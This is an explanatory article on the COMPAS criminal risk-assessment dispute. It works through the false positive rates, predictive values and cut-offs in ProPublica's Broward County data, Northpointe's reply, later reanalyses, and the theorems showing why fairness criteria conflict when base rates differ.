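# False positives, false negatives and their costs in criminal risk assessment: the COMPAS dispute

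## Risk scores, cut-offs and the two kinds of error

Criminal risk assessment means estimating how likely a person before the courts is to offend again or miss a court date, so that officials can decide how to treat that person. In the mid-twentieth century, judges and parole officers made this estimate from experience. Point scales came later, followed by statistical models fitted to the records of past offenders. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is one of these statistical tools, and probably the most disputed.

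In May 2016, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an article from the investigative newsroom ProPublica, called COMPAS biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, analysed the same data and concluded that the tool was not biased. The two sides had measured error differently. To follow either argument, a reader needs to know what COMPAS produces and what makes one of its labels wrong.

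### How COMPAS produces a score

Northpointe first developed COMPAS in 1998. By 2018 the company was doing business as equivant, whose *Risk Needs Assessments* page now lists COMPAS and a shorter revision, COMPAS-R. American agencies have used the tool at almost every stage of a criminal case. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010), a Florida State University study for the Broward sheriff, lists pretrial release, probation, programmes inside institutions, re-entry and parole.

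COMPAS uses information from official records, an interview and a questionnaire. The full version has 137 items, according to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Tool Profile*, but most of them are not used to predict crime. They measure needs, such as housing or drug treatment, that a probation officer might want to address. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to a critical study, puts the number of inputs to the risk assessment at six. Some inputs may combine several questions, which would explain why Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) counts 25 items behind the general recidivism (reoffending) score. That score is based mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. Northpointe built it to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment.

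The guide gives the form of the calculation for a related scale, which predicts violent offences. The software multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A history of violence, past non-compliance with supervision, and problems with work and education raise the total, while being older now or at first arrest lowers it. In one invented case in the guide, a 51-year-old man with several past arrests for assault and other violence, first arrested at 33, has a violence score of 3 out of 10. His score would have been 8 if he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16.

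Those scores out of ten are ranks within a norm group, a reference sample of offenders. The software compares a person's weighted total with the group's totals and reports which tenth of the group it falls in. In the guide's composite norm group of 7,381 people, raw totals for general recidivism ran from −2.84 to 1.87. A total of −0.40 or below gives a score of 4 or less, and a total above 0.20 gives a score of 8 or more. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

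A score of 7 therefore means that roughly six-tenths of the norm group looked less risky, not that the person has a 70 per cent chance of reoffending. The same person could score differently against a different norm group. To attach a probability to a score, researchers have to follow up people with that score and count the outcomes. New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) did this for people on probation. The share with a new arrest rose from 9.1 per cent at a score of 1 to 64.1 per cent at a score of 10, and was 53.8 per cent for the high band as a whole.

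Nearly half of the people in New York's high band had no new arrest, but actual and expected rates were close across the scores, so this doesn't make the forecast a bad one. According to the guide for practitioners, the scales can identify high-risk groups but not particular high-risk individuals, and staff should be expected to override the computed risk in about a tenth of cases. Individual errors of the kind disputed in 2016 appear only when someone turns the score into a yes-or-no answer.

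### From score to label in Broward County

The Broward sheriff's office began to use COMPAS in May 2008. Its staff interviewed people in the main jail, some of them at half past two or four in the morning, before the hearing at which a judge first considers release. An assessment took about twenty minutes. The charges could be minor. Angwin and colleagues open their article with an 18-year-old arrested with a friend in 2014 over a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80 in total.

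The judge received three scores, for violence, recidivism and failure to appear in court. The sheriff's protocol based supervision on a combination of the three. People scoring 1 to 5 reported in person every other month and telephoned weekly, those scoring 6 or 7 had more frequent contact, and the protocol recommended electronic monitoring for those scoring 8 to 10. Blomberg and colleagues found it difficult to tell how much the judge relied on the scores.

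A cut-off is the score at and above which a person is treated as higher risk. Broward's protocol in effect had two, at 6 and 8, neither of which is the line between low and medium. The ranking does not determine where a cut-off should go. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used a cut-off of 5 for its test, so that medium and high scores together count as higher risk. It based this choice on a remark in Northpointe's guide that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a statistical analysis of the dispute, reports that some critics thought this cut-off too low and preferred to flag only scores of 8 and above.

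ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. It then matched them to county criminal records by name and date of birth, a method that produced a wrong match in 3.75 per cent of a random sample of 400.

In these data, reoffending means a new arrest within two years, specifically a jail booking for an offence committed after the one that led to the assessment. Traffic tickets and some breaches of municipal ordinances did not count, nor did arrests for missing a court hearing or later charges for older crimes. Arrests are only a proxy for crimes committed. The journalists excluded anyone for whom they believed they had less than two years of records, which left 7,214 people.

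### Four measures from one table

With one cut-off and two possible outcomes, every defendant falls into one of four cells.

| | Labelled low (1–4) | Labelled higher risk (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest within two years | 2,681 | 1,282 | 3,963 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,216 | 2,035 | 3,251 |
| Total | 3,897 | 3,317 | 7,214 |

The table shows 1,282 false positives, people who had a higher-risk label and no recorded reoffending in the follow-up period. It also shows 1,216 false negatives, people who had a low-risk label and a recorded new offence in that period. The label matched the recorded outcome for the other 4,716 people, or 65 per cent of the total.

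Each standard measure turns these counts into a rate by dividing by the number of people in a different group.

| Measure | Divides by | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | everyone | 3,251 ÷ 7,214 | 45.1% |
| False positive rate | people who did not reoffend | 1,282 ÷ 3,963 | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | people who reoffended | 1,216 ÷ 3,251 | 37.4% |
| Positive predictive value | people labelled higher risk | 2,035 ÷ 3,317 | 61.4% |

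The false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend who had a higher-risk label, was 32.3 per cent. It is easy to confuse with the share of people with a higher-risk label who did not reoffend, which was 38.6 per cent, or 100 minus the positive predictive value. Both figures count the same 1,282 people, and either could be loosely described as "how often the tool wrongly flags someone". The false positive rate matters to a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance of getting a higher-risk label anyway. The second figure is the useful one for a judge, who has a flagged defendant in court and cannot yet know whether that person will reoffend. The same distinction applies to low-risk labels, since 37.4 per cent of reoffenders had one and 31.2 per cent of people with one reoffended.

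A mistake in the data shows how differently these measures behave. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that the file of 7,214 people included some assessed after 1 April 2014, too late for two full years of follow-up. The journalists had kept anyone with two years of records, and also anyone who reoffended within two years, however recent the assessment. All 998 people in the file assessed after that date were therefore reoffenders.

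Removing the 998 reoffenders lowers the base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent and the positive predictive value from 61 to 52 per cent, because positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate in a way that the two error rates do not. The false positive rate stays the same because it is calculated only from non-reoffenders, and the correction removes none. The false negative rate barely changes, from 37.4 to 37.3 per cent, because the 998 happened to have almost the same mix of low and higher scores as the other reoffenders. The correction came three years after the dispute began, and both ProPublica and Northpointe had argued from the uncorrected file, so most of the literature repeats the uncorrected counts.

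### What happens when the cut-off moves

Suppose Broward had flagged only scores of 8 and above. The 1,914 people in the medium band would then have counted as low risk. Those who never reoffended would no longer be false positives, but those who did would become false negatives. Raising the cut-off only removes flags, so it can never add a false positive or remove a false negative. Lowering it does the reverse. A cut-off of 1 flags everybody and misses no reoffender, while a cut-off above the top score produces no false positives but misses every reoffender.

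Raising the cut-off to reduce false positives can add many false negatives. Only 1,403 people in the file scored 8 or more, so even if all of them had reoffended, a cut-off of 8 would have classed at least 1,848 of the 3,251 reoffenders as low risk, a false negative rate of 57 per cent or more. Whether fewer false positives justify that rate depends on how much worse one error is than the other, which the table does not show.

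A score that ranks people better can reduce both kinds of error at once. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Northpointe's guide classes 0.65 to 0.69 as modest to moderate accuracy and 0.70 to 0.75 as moderate to strong. The New York probation study found an AUC of 0.71. For Broward, ProPublica calculated a similar measure that also accounts for how soon people reoffend, and got 0.664 from the ten scores and 0.636 from the three bands. A lower figure is expected for the bands because they discard the difference between, say, a 5 and a 7.

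The AUC does not depend on a cut-off, so an agency cannot use it to choose one. Two tools with the same AUC may produce quite different numbers of false positives and false negatives once the agency sets a cut-off.

### Three ways to compare groups

Each of these measures can be calculated separately for two groups of defendants, and people who call a tool fair or biased often mean that one of the measures does or does not match across the groups. Chouldechova gives exact definitions of the three measures that matter most here. In the definitions below, S is the score, c is the cut-off, R is a person's group, and Y is the outcome, which is 1 for someone who reoffends and 0 for someone who does not.

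Calibration means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, regardless of group. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | S = s, R) is the same for both groups at every score s.

A score satisfies predictive parity at a cut-off c if its positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | S ≥ c, R), is the same for both groups.

Error rate balance means that the false positive rate, P(S ≥ c | Y = 0, R), and the false negative rate, P(S < c | Y = 1, R), are each the same for both groups.

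Calibration and predictive parity concern how many people with a given score or label reoffend, whereas error rate balance concerns how people who did or did not reoffend had been labelled.

Calibration and predictive parity are closely related, but a score can have the first without the second. Suppose everyone a tool labels "higher risk" scores either 5 or 10, and that in both groups 40 per cent of people scoring 5 reoffend and 80 per cent of people scoring 10 do. If three-quarters of the flagged people in one group score 5, that group's positive predictive value is 50 per cent. If three-quarters of the flagged people in the other group score 10, its positive predictive value is 70 per cent. Each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, but people labelled "higher risk" reoffend more often in the second group.

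## What ProPublica and Northpointe each found in the same data

ProPublica tested COMPAS for error rate balance and found a wide gap between Black and white defendants, while Northpointe tested it for predictive parity and found a narrow one. Both calculated their results correctly from the same eight counts. The dispute, which other researchers joined, was over which result would be evidence of bias. ProPublica also offered a regression as separate evidence, but it has held up less well than the counts.

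### ProPublica's counts by race

The journalists picked Broward because it is a large county that uses COMPAS before trial, in a state with strong open-records laws. They got the scores through a public-records request and took each person's race from the sheriff's records. Their method of counting errors on either side of a cut-off, here a score of 5, came from a 2006 study of 532 men on work release. In that study, a different risk tool wrongly classed 42.7 per cent of African Americans as high risk, against 27.7 per cent of white men.

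The file of 7,214 people included 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black, labelled low | Black, labelled higher risk | White, labelled low | White, labelled higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest within two years | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest within two years | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
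| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were 1.7 times as likely as Black defendants to have a low-risk label. ProPublica described the rate as almost double in both cases. The separate COMPAS score for violent offences showed the same pattern. Its false positive rates were 38.1 per cent for Black defendants and 18.5 per cent for white defendants, and its false negative rates were 38.4 per cent for Black defendants and 62.6 per cent for white defendants.

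Angwin and colleagues illustrated the two errors with two defendants. The 18-year-old Black woman arrested over the bicycle and scooter had four juvenile misdemeanours and scored 8. A 41-year-old white man arrested for shoplifting tools worth $86.35 had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and he scored 3. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was serving eight years for stealing electronics from a warehouse. Two hand-picked cases can't establish a pattern, so the claim of bias depends on the counts of each error.

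### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered in July 2016 with a 37-page report, *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*, by its researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. Northpointe's shorter *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias.

In its longer report, Northpointe separated "model errors" from "target population errors". Model errors are the false positive rate (the share of people who did not reoffend but were labelled higher risk) and the false negative rate (the share of people who reoffended but were labelled low risk), each calculated within the group that did not or did reoffend. Target population errors are the share of people labelled higher risk who did not reoffend and the share of people labelled low risk who did. Northpointe argued that model errors are of "no practical use" to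 an official assessing someone, because the official does not yet know whether that person will reoffend.

The racial gap is small when measured by target population errors, which are the share of people with each label whose outcome did not match it. Among people labelled higher risk, 37 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants did not reoffend. Among people labelled low risk, 35 per cent of Black defendants and 29 per cent of white defendants reoffended. So Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants with the same label. A tool that exaggerated the risk of Black defendants should have produced the opposite result.

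Northpointe also reported an AUC of 0.69 for each group and called this "accuracy equity". Groups with equal AUCs can still have very different error rates, because each AUC compares reoffenders only with non-reoffenders in the same group. If every Black defendant's raw score rose by the same amount, the AUC for Black defendants would not change, but more of them would score above a given cut-off.

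Hamilton (2019), in *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, found that Black reoffenders in Broward had an average score of 6.24 and Black non-reoffenders 4.22, while the white averages were 4.72 and 2.94. Reoffenders averaged about two points more than non-reoffenders in each group, so the score separates them about equally well. But both Black averages are more than a point higher than the corresponding white ones. Using the same cut-off of 5 for both groups therefore flags a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants, both among those who reoffend and among those who do not.

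Hamilton, a lawyer and criminologist at the University of Surrey, mainly studied how the two sides argued, and criticised the company more than ProPublica. Northpointe capitalised "Model Errors" and "Target Population Errors" as if they were established terms, but Hamilton could not find them in its earlier public documents about COMPAS. The company's 2017 guide for practitioners also cites similar false positive and true positive rates across groups in a Californian county as evidence of fairness, although Northpointe had told ProPublica that such rates were the wrong measure. Even the AUC that Northpointe put forward summarises true and false positive rates across all possible cut-offs.

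These inconsistencies are good reason to distrust Northpointe's claim that its measures were simply the correct ones. But they don't make the measures wrong, since those are still the figures a judge can use when deciding about a flagged defendant.

Hamilton also tested whether chance could explain the gaps in Northpointe's preferred figures, using a sample of 5,278 Black and white defendants, and concluded that it could not. By that strict test, COMPAS lacks predictive parity. Hamilton took the higher reoffending rate among Black defendants labelled low risk as a sign of harm to them. That interpretation is hard to accept, because the higher rate means that they were on average riskier than white defendants with the same label, so the labelling was, if anything, lenient towards them.

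ProPublica stood by its findings in a general reply. It did not deny that the scores were about equally predictive for both groups, but said the scores looked different to defendants, particularly those wrongly classed as future criminals. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

The same reply confuses the two perspectives when it states that 45 per cent of Black "higher risk" defendants were misclassified, compared with 23 per cent of white ones. Those are the false positive rates, which are calculated among people who did not reoffend. Among people labelled higher risk, Northpointe's figures show that 37 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants were misclassified, so the rate was higher for white defendants.

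ProPublica's reply also compared the number of people flagged with the number who reoffended. Among Black defendants, COMPAS labelled 59 per cent higher-risk and 51 per cent reoffended. Among white defendants, the figures were 35 and 39 per cent. Hamilton made a similar comparison and called the tool harsher on Black defendants. But this result depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 8, Hamilton's figures show that COMPAS flagged 27 per cent of Black and 11 per cent of white defendants, far fewer than reoffended in either group. The number flagged need not match the number who reoffend, because giving everyone who scores from 5 to 10 the same label does not predict that all of them will reoffend.

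### A test borrowed from educational testing

In September 2016 Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three researchers from outside Northpointe, published *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica. They said that they were not endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk assessment at sentencing. They worried that a mistaken finding of bias would discredit risk assessment tools when both American parties supported reducing imprisonment. They came from a university, a criminal justice institute and the administrative office of the federal courts, which have their own risk tool.

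Their main complaint was that ProPublica had ignored an accepted way to test for bias. Under the professional standards for educational and psychological tests, a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups, but not simply because one group has a higher average score. This standard is close to calibration, and researchers usually check it with a regression that predicts the outcome from the score, the person's group, and a term combining the two. The group term (the intercept) shows whether one group reoffends more at every score, and the combined term (the slope) shows whether each extra point on the scale adds more risk for one group than for the other.

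Flores and colleagues ran this test on 5,278 of ProPublica's defendants, taking age and sex into account. Each extra point on the ten-point scale multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 1.30. Being Black multiplied them by 1.09 and the combined term was 0.99, and neither differed significantly from 1, the value that means no effect. The AUC was 0.69 for white and 0.70 for Black defendants. Rearrest rates in the three bands were also fairly close:

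| COMPAS band | White defendants rearrested | Black defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 29% | 35% |
| Medium (5–7) | 53% | 56% |
| High (8–10) | 73% | 75% |

When Hamilton ran the test without age and sex, the slopes again matched. But at the same score, the odds of a new arrest were 1.14 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and this time the difference was statistically significant. Whether the score passes the test exactly therefore depends on which other variables the model includes, but the score does not overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones in either version.

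In the rejoinder by Flores and colleagues, COMPAS passed the standard test for predictive bias, which is strong evidence against one kind of bias. But the gap that ProPublica reported also appears in the rejoinder's own tables. At a cut-off of 5, the false positive rate was 42 per cent for Black defendants and 22 per cent for white defendants. Flores and colleagues argued that their reanalysis called ProPublica's conclusions into question, but it mostly showed that a score can pass this test while its false positives fall much more heavily on one group.

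In their rejoinder, Flores and colleagues had a stronger objection to one of ProPublica's smaller claims. ProPublica had also modelled how quickly people reoffended. In that model, white defendants in the high band were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as white defendants in the low band, while the figure for Black defendants was 2.99. ProPublica concluded that the score performed differently for the two groups, although the p-value for the difference was 0.0574, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Flores and colleagues said a much stricter threshold would have been appropriate for a sample of more than 10,000 people.

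### The cut-off and the base rates

Northpointe objected that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica replied that it had repeated the analysis counting only scores of 8 and above as higher risk, and that the disparity became starker. In that analysis, 16 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend were flagged, compared with 5 per cent of white defendants who did not reoffend.

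At the higher cut-off, the ratio of Black to white defendants' false positive rates grew from about two to one to about three to one, while the difference shrank from 21 percentage points to 11. The tool also missed many more reoffenders. In the slightly smaller sample that Flores and colleagues used, the false negative rate at this cut-off was 62 per cent for Black defendants and 80 per cent for white defendants. ProPublica's choice of cut-off therefore affects how large the gap looks on each measure, but the gap runs in the same direction at both cut-offs.

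Flores and colleagues objected to using any single cut-off, because Northpointe designed COMPAS to give probabilities across three bands, not to declare that someone will or won't reoffend. This is a fair reason not to treat every flagged person who doesn't reoffend as a mistake by the software, but a less persuasive reason to ignore the error rates. A judge who must release or detain someone has to apply some cut-off, and the people it misclassifies bear the consequences.

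Northpointe's more basic objection was that ProPublica had failed to account for differences in base rates. About 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants in the file reoffended. The company argued that the unequal error rates were a natural consequence of applying an unbiased scoring rule to groups with different score distributions.

Northpointe said both that model errors are calculated without the base rate and that different base rates had caused the gap in those errors between groups. Hamilton saw a contradiction, but both statements can be true. The base rate does not appear in the formula for the false positive rate. However, a group with a higher base rate tends to have more of the characteristics that raise a score, even among members who never reoffend, so a larger share of those members score above the cut-off.

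ProPublica responded on base rates by citing its regression, which included whether each person had gone on to reoffend. It also cited the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a higher-risk label should change an estimate of someone's odds of reoffending. This ratio is the share of reoffenders who received the label divided by the share of non-reoffenders who received it. It was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica said this meant that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one.

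ProPublica's own table shows that inference is wrong. A likelihood ratio multiplies the starting odds of reoffending. Black defendants started at 1,901 reoffenders to 1,795 non-reoffenders, or odds of 1.06, and multiplying by 1.61 gives 1.70, which is a 63 per cent chance. White defendants started at 0.65, and multiplying by 2.23 gives 1.45, a 59 per cent chance. The label moves the estimate further for white defendants, but the estimate still ends up lower.

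### What the 45 per cent figure means

ProPublica used a regression to test whether criminal history or age might explain the gap. It covered 6,172 people and predicted whether a defendant would score 5 or more. Besides race, it included sex, age, the number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. ProPublica reported that, after adjusting for the other factors, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to score 5 or more.

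The 45 per cent is an increase in probability, not in odds. The regression's coefficient for being Black is 0.477, which makes the odds of a higher score 61 per cent greater (e^0.477 is 1.61). The increase in probability depends on the defendant's other characteristics. ProPublica's figure fits a man between 25 and 45 who faced a felony charge, had no prior offences and did not reoffend. The model gives him a 17.9 per cent chance of a higher score if he is white and a 25.9 per cent chance if he is Black, which is 45 per cent more. For a man under 25 who is otherwise the same, the chances are 44.6 and 56.4 per cent, an increase of 27 per cent.

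Northpointe called ProPublica's regression model misspecified, and Flores and colleagues found it odd to predict a score from an arrest that happened later. ProPublica replied that it was testing whether race was related to the score among people who were otherwise alike, not trying to forecast reoffending. A regression can reasonably address that question, but this one could not control for everything COMPAS uses. The score also depends on questionnaire answers about matters such as drug use, which were not in the public records. If those answers differed between racial groups, the regression would attribute their effect to race.

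Age causes a similar problem. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out how COMPAS uses it. Under the weighted sum in Northpointe's guide, each extra year of age should lower the raw total by the same amount. They plotted everyone's raw total against age and looked at the lowest total at each age. These totals should belong to people with no criminal history before the current arrest and nothing else to raise their score, so they should show the effect of age alone. If the guide's formula were exact, they would form a straight line.

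The researchers estimate that the general recidivism total falls with age, but more slowly at older ages. It drops by 0.056 a year up to the age of about 33, by 0.032 a year from then until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. On these estimates, age alone gives an 18-year-old a raw total about 1.1 points higher than a 41-year-old's, which helps explain the pair of cases that opened ProPublica's article. In the composite norm group in Northpointe's guide, only 0.6 points separate the top of the low band from the bottom of the high band.

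Rudin and colleagues concluded that ProPublica's finding about race was invalid because it assumed a straight-line effect of age. Once they subtracted their own estimated curve for the effect of age, they concluded that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. However, ProPublica's published regression uses three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) rather than a straight line. Bands have a similar weakness, because they treat a man of 26 and a man of 44 as the same age. If Black defendants were younger than white defendants within a band, some of the effect of youth would show up as an effect of race.

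The reconstruction had none of the questionnaire items on substance abuse or on work and education, and only Northpointe could confirm the curve. The company responded that the formula in the guide was an informal description and that mathematical transformations of the inputs were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this as a sign that age may indeed enter the score as a curve. They also credited ProPublica for publishing its data and code, without which nobody could have found the flaw.

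So the 45 per cent figure is weak evidence that COMPAS treats otherwise similar people differently because of race. The error rates in the two tables are unaffected, since they are calculated from counts without any assumptions about age. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. A large gap in error rates can therefore arise even when a tool uses neither race nor criminal history, though this doesn't settle whether the gap is acceptable.

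### Who was in the sample

Flores and colleagues thought that ProPublica had tested COMPAS on the wrong people. They wrote that Northpointe developed the recidivism scales for people under supervision after their cases had ended, whereas ProPublica kept only defendants awaiting trial and discarded those on probation or parole. Pretrial tools usually predict different outcomes, such as failure to appear in court, and ProPublica did not count arrests for that. Northpointe said that the legal status of the people in the sample was unclear.

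ProPublica answered that the county's data recorded each person's status, and that it had kept the pretrial cases because Broward mainly used the scores before trial. This is a good answer for judging what happened in Broward. Rudin and colleagues describe the county as making pretrial release decisions with a parole score. If the county was using a scale on people it was not designed for, the scale's errors there matter even more. The objection limits what anyone can conclude about COMPAS elsewhere, and it also applies to the rejoinder, which found no bias using the same pretrial defendants.

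None of these critics noticed the sample's most serious fault, which was that ProPublica had mistakenly kept 998 reoffenders. Barenstein also corrected this error separately for each race, and the correction affects the two sides' figures very differently.

| Measure | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
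| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

Correcting ProPublica's mistake barely changes its main finding, but it changes Northpointe's figures more. Among people labelled higher risk, the share who did not reoffend rises from 37 to 45 per cent for Black defendants and from 41 to 51 per cent for white defendants. The label was therefore wrong about flagged people more often than either side had thought. The difference between the groups also grows from four points to six, so predictive parity holds a little less well in the corrected data. Flagged Black defendants are still more likely to reoffend than flagged white defendants.

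Barenstein did not correct other oddities in the file. For example, ProPublica had dropped the last 756 people on its list for no apparent reason, although many of them had been assessed early enough for a full follow-up.

### The costs that neither side set

In an appendix to its report, Northpointe also accused ProPublica of failing to report that the comparison of error rates was inconclusive. At a cut-off of 5, COMPAS flagged 72.0 per cent of Black reoffenders and 52.3 per cent of white reoffenders, but it also flagged 44.9 per cent of Black non-reoffenders and 23.5 per cent of white non-reoffenders. It was therefore more accurate for Black defendants among those who reoffended and for white defendants among those who did not. Deciding which group had the better result overall requires a judgement about how much weight to give each difference.

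According to the appendix, a cost function could resolve this by weighting each kind of error and adding up the total, but Northpointe did not include that analysis.

A rough calculation from ProPublica's tables shows that COMPAS produced about 22 false positives and 14 false negatives for every 100 Black defendants, and about 14 false positives and 19 false negatives for every 100 white defendants. Which group has the higher total depends on how the two errors are weighted. If they are equally bad, the total is higher for Black defendants, at 36 against 33. If missing a reoffender is twice as bad as wrongly flagging someone, the total is slightly higher for white defendants, at 52 against 51 (calculated from unrounded rates).

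Among Black defendants there were 1.4 false positives for every false negative, compared with 0.7 among white defendants. Hamilton inferred from these ratios that the algorithm treats a missed reoffender as a worse mistake when the person is Black. But nobody chose the ratios, which resulted from applying one cut-off to two groups with different scores. Flores and colleagues came closer to the real choice, which is where to set the cut-off. Without stating their own preference, they remarked that some people would prefer a high cut-off because it labels fewer people high risk, while others with little tolerance for crime and victimization would prefer a low one.

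ProPublica replied that the comparison Northpointe wanted would not help answer its own question of whether higher scores fell unequally on Black and white defendants. In its articles, ProPublica made a strong case that a mistaken high score harms the person who gets it, but it too never said how many more missed reoffenders would be acceptable to spare one person that mistake.

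## Why equal error rates and equal predictive values conflict

Northpointe had argued that unequal error rates naturally result from applying one scoring rule to groups with different base rates. Later in 2016, two papers formalized that argument. Chouldechova dealt with scores that have a cut-off, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, dealt with scores without one. The problem was older than COMPAS. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers working on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of fairness and showed that they could not all hold at once (Smola and Smola, 2026, *The Pokémon Theorem*).

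### Chouldechova's identity

The false positive rate (FPR), false negative rate (FNR), positive predictive value (PPV) and base rate are all calculated from the four cells of the same two-by-two table, so any three determine the fourth.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN reoffenders, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. If the PPV is 0.60, for example, there are two false positives for every three correct flags. The product of these two quantities is the number of false positives. Dividing it by (1 − p)N, the number of people who did not reoffend, gives Chouldechova's identity:

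FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For Black defendants in Broward, the three factors are 1,901 ÷ 1,795 = 1.059, 805 ÷ 1,369 = 0.588 and 1,369 ÷ 1,901 = 0.720. Their product is 0.448, the false positive rate ProPublica reported. The two figures must match because the identity follows from the definitions of the rates and holds however a tool works.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.60 and a false negative rate of 0.35 for both groups, and the base rates are those in ProPublica's data.

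| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 51.4% (Black defendants) | Base rate 39.4% (white defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 514 | 394 |
| Reoffenders flagged (65%) | 334 | 256 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged (two for every three reoffenders flagged) | 223 | 171 |
| All non-reoffenders | 486 | 606 |
| False positive rate | 46% | 28% |

The group with the higher base rate has more reoffenders to flag, and at a fixed PPV, more correct flags mean more false ones. The group also has fewer non-reoffenders, so those false positives make up a larger share of them, which is a higher false positive rate.

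If two groups share the same PPV and false negative rate, the ratio of their false positive rates equals the ratio of their base-rate odds, here 1.059 to 0.649, or 1.63. Other shared values of PPV and FNR would change the 46 and 28 per cent but not this ratio. ProPublica found a ratio of 1.91. By the identity, this is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the base rates, 0.85 from the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants, and 1.38 from COMPAS flagging a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. Barenstein's correction of the file does not weaken the conflict, because the corrected base rates of 43 and 30 per cent give a slightly higher ratio of odds.

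### Which measures can be equal together

The identity allows the two groups to be equal on any two of the three measures, but not on all three. The table keeps the figures for white defendants fixed and shows what the third figure for Black defendants must be when the other two match.

| Figures made equal to those of white defendants | False positive rate | False negative rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
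| None (actual figures) | 44.8% | 28.0% | 63.0% |
| PPV and false positive rate | 23.5% | 68.0% | 59.1% |
| PPV and false negative rate | 38.3% | 47.7% | 59.1% |
| Both error rates | 23.5% | 47.7% | 70.2% |

All of these combinations are arithmetically possible, but they are not equally sensible. Matching PPV and the false positive rate would mean missing 68 per cent of Black reoffenders, which Chouldechova calls a substantial drop in accuracy. A cut-off of 8 does better on both errors, with a false positive rate of about 16 per cent and a false negative rate of about 62 per cent, so someone would have to make the labels worse on purpose to reach the combination in the table. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ and equalise the error rates, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group.

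One exception to this conflict is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. Its PPV would be 100 per cent and its false positive rate zero in both groups, and its false negative rates could also be equal, however many reoffenders it missed. COMPAS has a PPV of only about 60 per cent, so the exception does not apply to it.

Even a calibrated score can have a different PPV in each group at a given cut-off. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes a method that can close this gap by choosing what share of people to flag at each score, so that people with the same label reoffend at the same rate in both groups. If the scores are only roughly calibrated, the remaining difference in PPV is at most twice the largest calibration error. Because the method equalises predictive values, it leaves the error rates unequal when base rates differ.

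### The theorem for scores without a cut-off

Flores and colleagues had objected to forcing COMPAS scores into two labels. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the conflict does not come from using a cut-off, so an agency cannot avoid it by giving judges the full score.

In their setting a score is a probability between 0 and 1, and they ask three things of it:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who score 0.3, 30 per cent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
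- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions correspond to equal false positive and false negative rates. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

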